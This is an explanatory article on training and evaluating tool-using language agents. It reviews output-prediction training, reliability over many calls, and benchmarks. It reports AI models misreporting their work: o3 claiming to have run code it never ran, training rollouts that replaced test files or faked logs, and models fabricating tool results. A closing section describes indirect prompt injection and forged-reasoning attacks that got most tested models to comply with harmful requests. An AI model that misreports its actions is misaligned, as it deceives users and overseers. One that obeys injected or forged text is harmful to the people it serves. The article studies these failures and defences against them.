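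Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2, and the useful range was 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.1, performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into rollouts with predictable but useless terminal output. L_env doesn't directly reward choosing commands with predictable results, because its gradient takes the commands as given and changes only the predictions of what follows them. The collapse therefore more likely came from large prediction updates to weights that the model also needed for choosing commands than from the model learning to prefer predictable results, though Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test this. They say they used 0.05 in all reported experiments, but their appendix lists 0.02 for the runs that started from a fine-tuned model.

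### Twelve successes and twenty-three

They trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed. Two were ordinary Qwen3 models. The third was a Qwen3-8B that other developers had already fine-tuned on about 15,000 transcripts written by a stronger model. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that succeed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public benchmark of 89 difficult terminal tasks, and the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks.

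| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70 | 5.17 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert SFT | 7.64 | 7.87 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17 | 10.79 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

Each model made 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench, five per task, so the percentages correspond to small counts. ECHO raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 for Qwen3-8B, from 23 to 48 for Qwen3-14B, and from 34 to 35 for the expert-trained model. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, so the 14B gain is fairly convincing, the 8B gain could be partly luck, and the expert-trained model shows no clear gain on this benchmark. The expert-trained model's success rate over three attempts fell slightly, from 14.38% to 13.82%, which contradicts their statement that ECHO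 improved every model on every benchmark.

Models trained with ECHO got better at predicting terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the models' loss on the terminal output in 2,168 transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B's loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token on the held-out tasks, and by about 30% on two less familiar sets of tasks. GRPO alone improved success rates but barely changed the loss, so a model can become a better agent without getting better at predicting outputs.

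ECHO seems to teach some of the same things as expert SFT. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO scored about the same as the expert-trained model with GRPO (63.7% against 63.5%), without expert transcripts. On Terminal-Bench it made up half of the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how terminals behave through interaction, while expert transcripts also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

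They also tried training without a reward, switching off the GRPO loss and continuing from their best 8B model for 100 steps on L_env alone. The success rate rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, by 10.0 on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a fourth set. For all but the held-out tasks, they had to discard rollouts that contained invalid tool calls, because otherwise the model learned mostly to predict its own failures. The figures use the best result reached during each run, which makes the gains look larger. These models trained without a reward or an expert to indicate which commands were good, so the improvements, if they hold up, must have come from the models' own interactions.

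### ActObs changes only the starting point

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, left reinforcement learning alone and changed the SFT loss to

L = −[ Σ_A log p(x_t | …) + λ Σ_O log p(x_t | …) ] / ( |A| + λ|O| ),

where A is the set of action tokens and O the set of tool-output tokens. With λ = 0 this is ordinary masked SFT. ActObs uses λ = 1, which gives every action token and output token the same weight. The task prompt stays masked. The divisor keeps the overall size of the loss similar when λ changes.

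Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal transcripts, in which outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. They then gave every model the same 135 steps of GRPO, with the outputs masked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores in per cent were:

| Model and stage | pass@1, masked SFT | pass@1, ActObs | pass@16, masked SFT | pass@16, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
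| 4B after SFT | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B after GRPO | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B after SFT | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B after GRPO | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

After SFT the two versions were close, with the masked one slightly ahead at 8B. This agrees with the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues, who stopped at SFT and found no consistent effect. After GRPO, however, the 4B ActObs model was better at every number of attempts. The 8B ActObs model was worse on a single attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21 for the masked model. At 8B, the masked model would therefore be better for someone who runs the agent once, and ActObs for a developer who can run many attempts and check them automatically.

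As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the 8B model's pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 gradually fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. This steady pattern makes it less likely that the results are due to chance. But the standard errors, about 0.5 points for pass@1 and 1.3 for pass@16, include only chance variation between attempts, not variation between training runs. For the 4B model, the whole difference in pass@16 comes from one task.

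ActObs also helped on 225 code-editing tasks that were not part of the training, in six programming languages. The 4B ActObs model was slightly behind the masked version after SFT, but after GRPO it solved 13.9% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 9.7% for the masked version.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ECHO themselves, with the weight of 0.05, in place of GRPO:

| Starting point | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, ECHO | pass@16, GRPO | pass@16, ECHO |
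|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, masked SFT | 5.6 | 5.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 4B, ActObs | 7.2 | 5.9 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| 8B, masked SFT | 12.3 | 9.6 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| 8B, ActObs | 11.0 | 11.4 | 27.0 | 24.7 |

None of these results resembles the doubling that Shrivastava and colleagues reported. The runs were shorter, but the models' starting points probably matter more. All four models had already learned from a stronger model's terminal transcripts, and in the original experiments, too, ECHO added a single success on Terminal-Bench when training started from such a model. ECHO may mainly help models that have had little practice with terminals.

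### Gradients and entropy

To find out why similar SFT models diverged under GRPO, Zhang and colleagues saved checkpoints during SFT and computed two gradients at each, one for the action tokens and one for the output tokens. Their cosine similarity is 1 if both losses push the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. It began at 0.83 and fell to noise within 10 to 20 steps, so learning to imitate commands improved the model's predictions of tool outputs only at the beginning of SFT.

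In masked training, the output gradient ended up about 41 times as long as the action gradient. With ActObs it was about half as long. The 41 partly reflects a small denominator, because the action gradient shrinks as the model fits the actions. But the masked model also became worse at predicting outputs than it had been before SFT. Unrelated gradients wouldn't cause this by themselves. In a plain gradient step on the actions, the ratio of the two changes in loss is

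change in output loss / change in action loss ≈ c × r,

where c is the cosine similarity and r is the ratio of the gradients' lengths. With r = 41, a cosine of only −0.02 would raise the output loss by about 0.8 for every 1.0 that the action loss fell. A conflict too small to stand out from the noise could therefore still do damage.

Zhang and colleagues link this to entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

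H = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is zero if one token has a probability of 1. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model had an average entropy of 0.779 on its own rollouts, compared with 0.716 for the masked model, and its probabilities had changed less since SFT. The two models had about the same entropy at the start of a command, but the ActObs model had higher entropy in the later parts, where the arguments, flags and file paths usually are.

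One Terminal-Bench task shows how this could help. The agent must start a virtual machine in a program called QEMU and leave it waiting at a login prompt. The default memory of 128 megabytes is too small for the machine to boot. All the models tried roughly the same launch command, but only the ActObs model after GRPO solved the task. In its successful attempt, it tried a dozen variants, changing the memory and other settings, before launching with 1,024 megabytes. The model ran out of time while waiting for the machine to start, but the test detected the login prompt and passed.

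The higher scores seem to depend on which alternatives keep some probability, since entropy alone doesn't explain them. Zhang and colleagues raised the masked model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which spreads out its probabilities, to match the ActObs model's entropy. No score changed by more than 0.7 points, and the model solved no additional tasks. The 8B models trained with ECHO had even higher entropy than the ActObs model trained with GRPO, but a lower pass@16.

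### Output that no model can predict

Some tool output is impossible to predict. In WebShop, a simulated online store, search results contain product codes such as B07DKGJR74. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen model gave the "JR" in that code a probability of about 10⁻¹². The cross-entropy loss on that token is 27.7 nats, as much as on 40 tokens combined that the model gives a probability of one half each. Training on such tokens uses up updates without teaching the model anything about shopping.

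PaW, their method, replaces the cross-entropy −log p with 1 − p, and ignores tokens whose probability is already above 0.2. What matters is how strongly each loss pushes up the logit of the token that appeared. For cross-entropy the push is 1 − p. For PaW's loss it is p(1 − p), up to the cut-off:

| Probability of the true token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from PaW's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1.00 | 10⁻¹² |
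| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

PaW therefore trains mostly on tokens that the model already finds somewhat plausible. Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the least probable tokens in WebShop and found that 81% were surface details, mainly product codes, while 0.2% contained information critical to the task. But the model also learns slowly from important output that it didn't expect at all, such as an unfamiliar error message.

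PaW also applies the prediction loss only to the 75% of steps where the model was least certain of its action. It weights the loss for each group of rollouts by 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward, so a group that always fails gets a weight of 1 and a group that always succeeds gets 0.

Adding PaW to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. These are averages over three training runs. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary cross-entropy, the scores dropped to 68.5% and 57.2%, below GRPO alone.

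Two differences may explain why ordinary cross-entropy worked in ECHO despite these results. PaW's weight can reach 1, which is 20 times ECHO's usual weight and five times the weight at which ECHO's runs could collapse. ECHO's terminal output was also mostly easy to predict after some training, when its average loss settled at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token. ECHO's extra loss therefore shrinks as the model learns, whereas a random product code keeps producing a large loss throughout training.

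PaW's largest gain was in WebShop, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The model reached only 4.0% with GRPO, because it rarely completed a purchase that earned any reward, so GRPO had little reward to train on. With PaW it reached 62.2%.

### Do the predictions have to be right?

If these methods work by teaching a model what its actions do, training on the wrong outputs shouldn't help. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling which outputs were paired with which actions. With the shuffled pairs, the success rate was 72.2% in ALFWorld and 61.2% in WebShop, close to GRPO alone, so most of PaW's gain depended on correct pairs. Replacing the outputs with random tokens also gave about the same scores as GRPO, but that result is less informative because PaW's loss hardly responds to tokens that the model gives very low probability.

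Zhang and colleagues ran similar controls for ActObs, but only up to the end of SFT. Shuffling the outputs cut the 8B model's pass@1 from 7.9% to 3.7%, while replacing them with unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9%. ActObs had no advantage at that stage, so these runs can show that mismatched outputs do harm, but not that correct outputs cause the gain after GRPO. Shrivastava and colleagues report no run of ECHO with mismatched outputs.

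The strongest evidence against the world-model explanation comes from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It studies a different kind of training, in which the model writes out a prediction of the next output and is rewarded for how close it is. In ALFWorld, with a list of permitted actions in the prompt, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 11.5% to 37.3%. Rewarding the model for matching an output from some other step made its predictions much less accurate, but its success rate was still 34.6%. When a coin flip decided the reward, the success rate was 30.4%. Without the list of permitted actions, the model trained on correct outputs did worst of the three.

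Most of the gain in that experiment therefore required no correct information about the environment. Che and colleagues found that the trained models considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often, whichever reward they received. ECHO, PaW and ActObs don't reward the model for writing predictions, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. But it means better scores after prediction training aren't enough to show that a better world model caused them.

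Other researchers accept the general idea but doubt that raw output is the right thing to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) points out that an output contains whatever the environment reveals, which may not be what the agent needs for its next decision. It instead trains the agent on targets the agent wrote itself about the aspects of the environment that affect its choices. This gave success rates up to 6.3 points higher than predicting the next output. *Model What Matters* (2026) keeps the real outputs but selects which parts of them to predict during reinforcement learning.

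### How this fits with Search-R1

In Search-R1, removing the mask made the trained models worse on average. But that experiment put the retrieved passages into the reward-weighted loss, as if the model had written them. ECHO and PaW keep tool outputs out of that loss and train the model to predict them with a separate loss that does not depend on the reward.

The four invented rollouts about the perfume Curious, one successful and three failed, show the difference. Leaving aside differences in length, each passage would get these total weights:

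| Passage | Rollouts that contain it | GRPO without the mask | ECHO's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perfume | 4 | 0 | 4λ |
| Spears's biography | 2 | 1.15 | 2λ |
| The town of McComb | 1 | −0.58 | λ |

Without the mask, GRPO makes the model worse at predicting the accurate article about McComb, whereas ECHO's loss makes it better at predicting all three passages. If all four rollouts had failed, the model would have learned nothing from the passages under unmasked GRPO, but ECHO's loss would have been the same.

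ECHO also divides the GRPO loss by the number of action tokens only, so long tool outputs don't dilute the training signal for the model's actions as they would if the mask were missing. ActObs does dilute that signal during SFT, because its loss averages over outputs as well as actions. But SFT doesn't weight tokens by advantage, so a failed rollout can't make an accurate output less likely, and the GRPO stage still masks tool outputs.

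The derivation of the mask still holds, because ECHO's prediction loss is a second objective and doesn't estimate the gradient of the expected reward. It can move the weights away from the values that would earn the most reward, as the runs with λ = 0.2 suggest. Developers can justify it only by showing that its side effects help.

Lu and colleagues ran the test closest to Search-R1's kind of task. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine, kept the search results out of the GRPO loss, and added PaW's prediction loss. The average score on Search-R1's seven datasets rose from 43.9% to 44.8% for a 3B model and from 47.9% to 48.8% for a 7B model. The gains are small, but there is no sign of the damage seen in Search-R1. None of the three papers compares a separate prediction loss with reward-weighted outputs on the same model, so the explanation fits the evidence but has not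 been tested directly.

### Small models and low scores

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and nearly all were Qwen models. No ECHO or ActObs model reached 13% on Terminal-Bench with a single attempt. A method that helps a model succeed at 48 of 445 attempts may do little for one that already succeeds at most of them, because the stronger model gets plenty of reward to learn from and can probably already predict how terminals behave.

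The results conflict on whether larger models gain more. ECHO's gain on Terminal-Bench was larger at 14B than at 8B, but PaW's gain in WebShop shrank from 8.0 points at 1.5B to 4.0 at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. ECHO and ActObs also trained models only on terminal tasks, where most output follows closely from the command. An agent that reads web pages sees far more text that its actions did not influence.

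### No count of invented outputs

The usual objection to training on tool outputs, which Verma puts most strongly, is that it teaches a model to invent them. None of the three papers tests whether it does. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well their models predicted real outputs, as did Lu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a proper test, because they trained models on the same transcripts with and without the mask. They counted errors and repeated commands in the rollouts, but not invented outputs.

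The success rates are mildly reassuring because terminal tasks end with tests of the machine's actual state, so a model that imagined its commands' results without running them would usually fail. But the tests wouldn't catch a model that did the work correctly and then described a check it never ran. ECHO's training harness could also hide some invented output, because it runs the first command it finds in each turn and might ignore any output the model made up after that command.

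ActObs may also give a model practice in starting a tool output. Every terminal output in its SFT data begins with the words "New Terminal Output:", and these fixed words accounted for the largest early improvement in prediction. A developer worried that the model will invent outputs could keep the opening words masked and train only on what follows. The model would still learn what commands do, but would get no direct practice in writing the words that begin an output.

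## o3's reports of code it never ran

The nonprofit research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release in April 2025. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues published the results that month as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version they tested often told users that it had run code, even though it had no tool for running code.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number and then questioned the answer. o3 replied that it had checked the number with a Python library, and it showed what it presented as the program's output, including timings. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error. It wrote that it had generated a real prime but had since closed the interpreter and couldn't get the number back.

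### What Transluce observed and what it guessed

Transluce gathered more than 1,000 conversations. People wrote the prompts for some, and an automated investigator built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to draw out false claims in others. Chowdhury and colleagues then searched the transcripts with classifiers and with Docent, their own analysis tool. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. They also counted 352 instances in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use, because many of the conversations were designed to produce the behaviour.

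The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also claimed to have run code they never ran. In the automated tests, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were more likely than its GPT-series models to falsely claim they had used a code tool.

The explanations are conjectures. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that ordinary causes, such as a tendency to agree with the user, probably contribute, but these don't explain why the o-series models did worse. They offer three more specific ideas:

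- **Rewards for correct answers.** If training checks only the final answer, a confident guess sometimes earns a reward and an admission of ignorance never does. Imagining a program's output may also help on some training problems, where the guess turns out to be right.
- **Missing tools.** The released o3 had Python, browsing and other tools, and used them in its reasoning, according to OpenAI. A model trained with a code tool may continue to write as if it had one when a tester takes it away.
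- **Missing reasoning.** As in gpt-oss, the harness removes reasoning from earlier turns. A user who asks how o3 found its prime is asking about text that is no longer in the context, so the model has to construct an account from the answer alone.

The third idea fits the conversation about the prime number well, since the false claims came in reply to follow-up questions. But missing reasoning only makes it harder to give a true account. The context contained no code tool or tool output, and the model could still have answered that it had no record of how it chose the number. Missing reasoning also can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, before any reasoning has been removed. Repeating the same conversations with the earlier reasoning left in would test the idea directly.

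OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. Its explanation is close to the first idea: in reinforcement learning, a model can learn to trick a fallible grader because success earns a high reward.

### Only the harness has a record

Suppose a coding agent ends two runs by telling the user, "All 14 tests pass." In the first run, the harness ran the tests and appended a result showing 14 passes. In the second, the agent edited a file and didn't run anything.

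Only the first context contains a tool message. But text the model writes itself can look just like a test result, and later computation can use it in the same way. The model may have learned to give less weight to results outside a tool message, but the architecture doesn't force it to.

The harness adds an entry to its log only when it runs a call, and the model can't write to the log unless a tool gives it access. A program can therefore check each action the agent reports against the log. If there is no entry for a test run, the agent's claim that it ran the tests is false, however convincing the output looks.

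A matching log entry proves only that the call happened. Lambert notes that during the training of the Tmax terminal agents, some rollouts replaced test files with files that did nothing, or faked programs with simulated logs. The harness ran those commands and returned real outputs, but the outputs didn't show that the work had been done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a related behaviour seen in GPT-5.1, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The log would show a real call there too, so someone also has to check what the call did.

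### Four places to invent something

A model can invent something at several points in the loop, and the remedy depends on where it happens.

The model may call a tool that doesn't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has often seen `delete_file` and calls `wipe_disk`, or adds an override flag that isn't in the schema for a money transfer. This is the easiest invention to catch, since the harness can compare the name and arguments with its list of tools. The paper argues that this check must come before the permission gate, the component that decides which tools an agent may use. The gate has rules only for known tools, so it may never evaluate an invented one.

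The model may also write a valid call that never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models. Among the runs it classed as semantically wrong, the share with fabricated tool use was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The nonzero figures would be lower as shares of all runs.

Much of this came from the harness. In 469 of the wrong runs by proprietary models, the model called no tool, and in 462 of those it had written an action and a final answer in one go. The harness had no stop sequence after the action, and its parser gave priority to the final answer, so the episode ended before the action could run. The answer then contained the result the model expected. Some gpt-oss users saw the same thing when they removed the call token from the stop list. Changing the interface can change the behaviour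 a lot. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its native function calling.

A call can also run properly and return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this by asking for exact values that only a tool could supply, requiring the model to call the tool, and then injecting an unusable result. Some agents gave a value anyway. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks couldn't detect the problem because they gave an invented value and an honest report of failure the same score, since neither is the requested value.

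Warnings in the prompt helped when they gave the model something to report instead of an answer. For the San Francisco weather question, you might instruct the model to reply "reading unavailable" if the temperature field is empty. This fits the idea that models invent values partly because the task seems to require one.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model in determining how agents failed. A second model that monitored the agent, checked its work against the structured tool outputs and sent back corrections reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries. The paper also tested how well two language models agreed when they judged the agents' behaviour, using the statistic

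κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

On the same runs, they reached 0.58 when sorting behaviour into categories and 0.91 when comparing answers with the known truth. Published rates of "deception" or "fabrication" may therefore depend quite heavily on the judge.

A model may report an action that it never attempted, as o3 did. Neither a list of valid tools nor a check on returned values would catch this, because there is no call to examine. The harness has to compare the final answer with its own log of tool calls.

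### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published the longest series of measurements. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it reported the share of responses classified as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Representative ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

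To get these reductions, OpenAI gave the model impossible tasks in training, disabled its tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't finish. The broken-tool test closely resembles that training, so it probably overstates the improvement in other situations. The last row is better evidence about ordinary use. It comes from a monitor that read the models' reasoning and flagged less than half as many responses from GPT-5 as from o3. But the row covers many kinds of deception, some of them minor, and the monitor made mistakes. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it flagged 84% of the deceptive cases.

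OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that some problems were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. Invented facts appeared to have increased, although OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. On internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks or continuing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. In a second test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the developer prompt that it uses in its own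 products to prevent this behaviour.

Fabricated tool use seems to have fallen substantially in OpenAI's models since o3. The drop is hard to express as a single number because OpenAI changed its tests between releases, and a ratio to GPT-5.6 Sol can't be combined with the rates for o3. OpenAI also did the grading itself. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about a separate internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Outside studies don't make up for these limits, because several of the 13 models in the April 2026 comparison, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old.

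### A hundred calls in a row

Even rare errors matter when a task needs many calls. If each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n calls all succeed with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each call succeeds 99% of the time, an agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 calls without an error, compared with about 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent make about ten times as many calls, so a small improvement per call can make a long task possible.

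The assumption that errors are independent doesn't hold for real agents, and the assumption that one error ruins the task is often wrong too, because an agent can repair an error it notices. If a command fails because of a misspelled file name, the error message goes into the context and the agent can try again. Suppose 1% of calls go wrong but the agent notices and fixes 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of calls then do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing a 100-call task rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent can't repair an invented temperature this way, because it looks like a successful reading and gives the agent no reason to try again.

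Errors can also lead to more errors, because they stay in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, calls this self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the earlier paper's main experiment, in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running sum. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and earlier mistakes in the history made new ones more likely. Larger models showed the effect too, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

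*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a Gemma model performed significantly better when shown only its most recent turns, because fewer of its old mistakes remained in its context. Telling models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem and used more of the context. Deleting old turns suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but a coding agent may need a file it read 50 calls ago. Summarising the history is a compromise, but if a summary repeats an invented test result as fact, the error remains after the evidence against it has been removed.

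A developer can't predict how many tasks will succeed from the average success rate per call alone, because errors may cluster in a few runs. Suppose nine runs out of ten contain no errors, and in the tenth each call succeeds 90% of the time. The average success rate per call is 99%, and 90% of the runs get through 100 calls without an error. If the errors were spread evenly across runs, only 37% would.

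Some long tasks show this pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to the context window filling up. The survey also cites evidence that coding agents' failures cluster at particular stages, and that runs show measurable signs of trouble before they fail.

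### All k attempts

Averages hide this variation, so a better test is to repeat the same task. Yao, who led the work on ReAct, and colleagues introduced τ-bench for this in 2024. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request, such as changing a flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow the company's rules and call tools that read or change a database. τ-bench checks the state of the database at the end, so an agent that claims to have changed a booking without calling the tool fails.

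The measure is pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 6/10 = 60%, and pass^5 is zero. As k rises, pass^k falls while pass@k rises.

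The latest version is τ³-bench. In June 2026, its highest score on the aggregator LLM Stats was 72.9%, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The site had results for only four models, all reported by their developers and none verified, so this isn't a reliable ranking of the best agents. On τ-Knowledge, a recent test from the same family that requires agents to retrieve knowledge, the best pass^1 rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May.

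In April 2026, Steel.dev listed overall pass^1 scores on the older τ-bench of 63.2% for GLM-5 and 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. The highest score listed was 88.2%, for Step-3.5-Flash, but the entries mix different set-ups. Errors in the tasks also affect the scores, so Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses a curated subset of the 50 airline tasks. It also scores consistency separately from accuracy.

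A pass^1 score is just average accuracy, and gives no information about consistency. Wizwand's *Tool-use agent evaluation on τ-bench airline* has scores for up to five attempts in April 2026, though only for older open models. It labels them pass@k, but they fall as k rises, so they must be pass^k. With Qwen3-32B as the model, three ways of running the agent scored, in per cent:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
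|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 30.4 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| FAMA | 26.8 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| SR | 25.2 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, ReAct's pass^5 would be 0.304⁵, or about 0.3%. It is actually 14%, because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. If the agent has solved a task four times out of four, it has about a 95% chance of solving it again (14.0 / 14.8).

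The best method also depends on k. ReAct is ahead on a single attempt, but FAMA is ahead when all five attempts have to succeed. If the test used all 50 airline tasks, FAMA's lead at k = 5 is nine tasks to seven, which could easily be chance. SR is 1.6 points behind FAMA on one attempt, but at k = 5 its score is less than half of FAMA's.

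## Forged roles in tool outputs: how models judge who is speaking

The failures described so far were accidental. An attacker can also cause one deliberately by writing instructions where an agent will read them through a tool, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs access only to a web page, email or file that the agent may open, not to the model, the harness or the user's account.

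Suppose the weather function in the gpt-oss example returned the temperature followed by an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. If the model then wrote a call to an email function, the harness would run it. Harmony ranks tool messages last, but no software enforces that ranking.

A model that obeys the sentence may have processed it as tool output and acted on it anyway, or may have processed it as if the user had written it. Both lead to the same call, so the model's behaviour alone doesn't show which one happened. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) therefore looked at the model's internal activity in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

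### How the role probes work

At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A role probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and estimates which role the token belongs to:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_s · h + b_s), summing over all roles s.

The weights w and offsets b belong to the probe, and the language model doesn't change. The roles are system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. Ye and colleagues call the user role's probability "Userness" and the reasoning role's probability "CoTness", after chain of thought.

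For each model, Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage inside the tags of each of the five roles. Because the words were the same for all five roles, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden states. With ordinary conversations, it could have learned the style and ignored the tags, since text in user messages usually sounds like a user. The researchers left the tags' own tokens out of the training data. Where a template puts the answer after the reasoning, they added random filler to the other examples so that the probe couldn't infer the role from position.

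They required a probe to classify new web passages accurately and to identify the roles in real conversations, although it had never been trained on conversations. In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the answers 5%.

### Style against label

When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from the tomato conversation, the reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness. When they then put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, despite the "user" label.

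They repeated the test on four models with messages from 200 real conversations. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as in an injection. For the text that users had written, the average probabilities were:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
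| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. But their results show that the tags have some effect, since Toolness was at most 5.3% in user tags and rose in every model when the tags changed. A linear probe also reads only certain directions in the hidden state, so the model could encode the correct label elsewhere. The table does show that style moves the hidden state in the same directions as the tags do, and much further.

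For the system role, position matters more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the sequence approached 100% Systemness. When Ye and colleagues moved the real system prompt, with its tags, to the hundredth token, its Systemness averaged about 5%.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to forge that reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They added to each request a passage, written by another language model, that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. They tried each forgery once, without refining it. The six OpenAI models they tested complied with 0 to 4% of the requests without the forgery and an average of 60% with it. Both gpt-oss models and o4-mini exceeded 80%, and the three GPT-5 models ranged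 from 17% to 52%.

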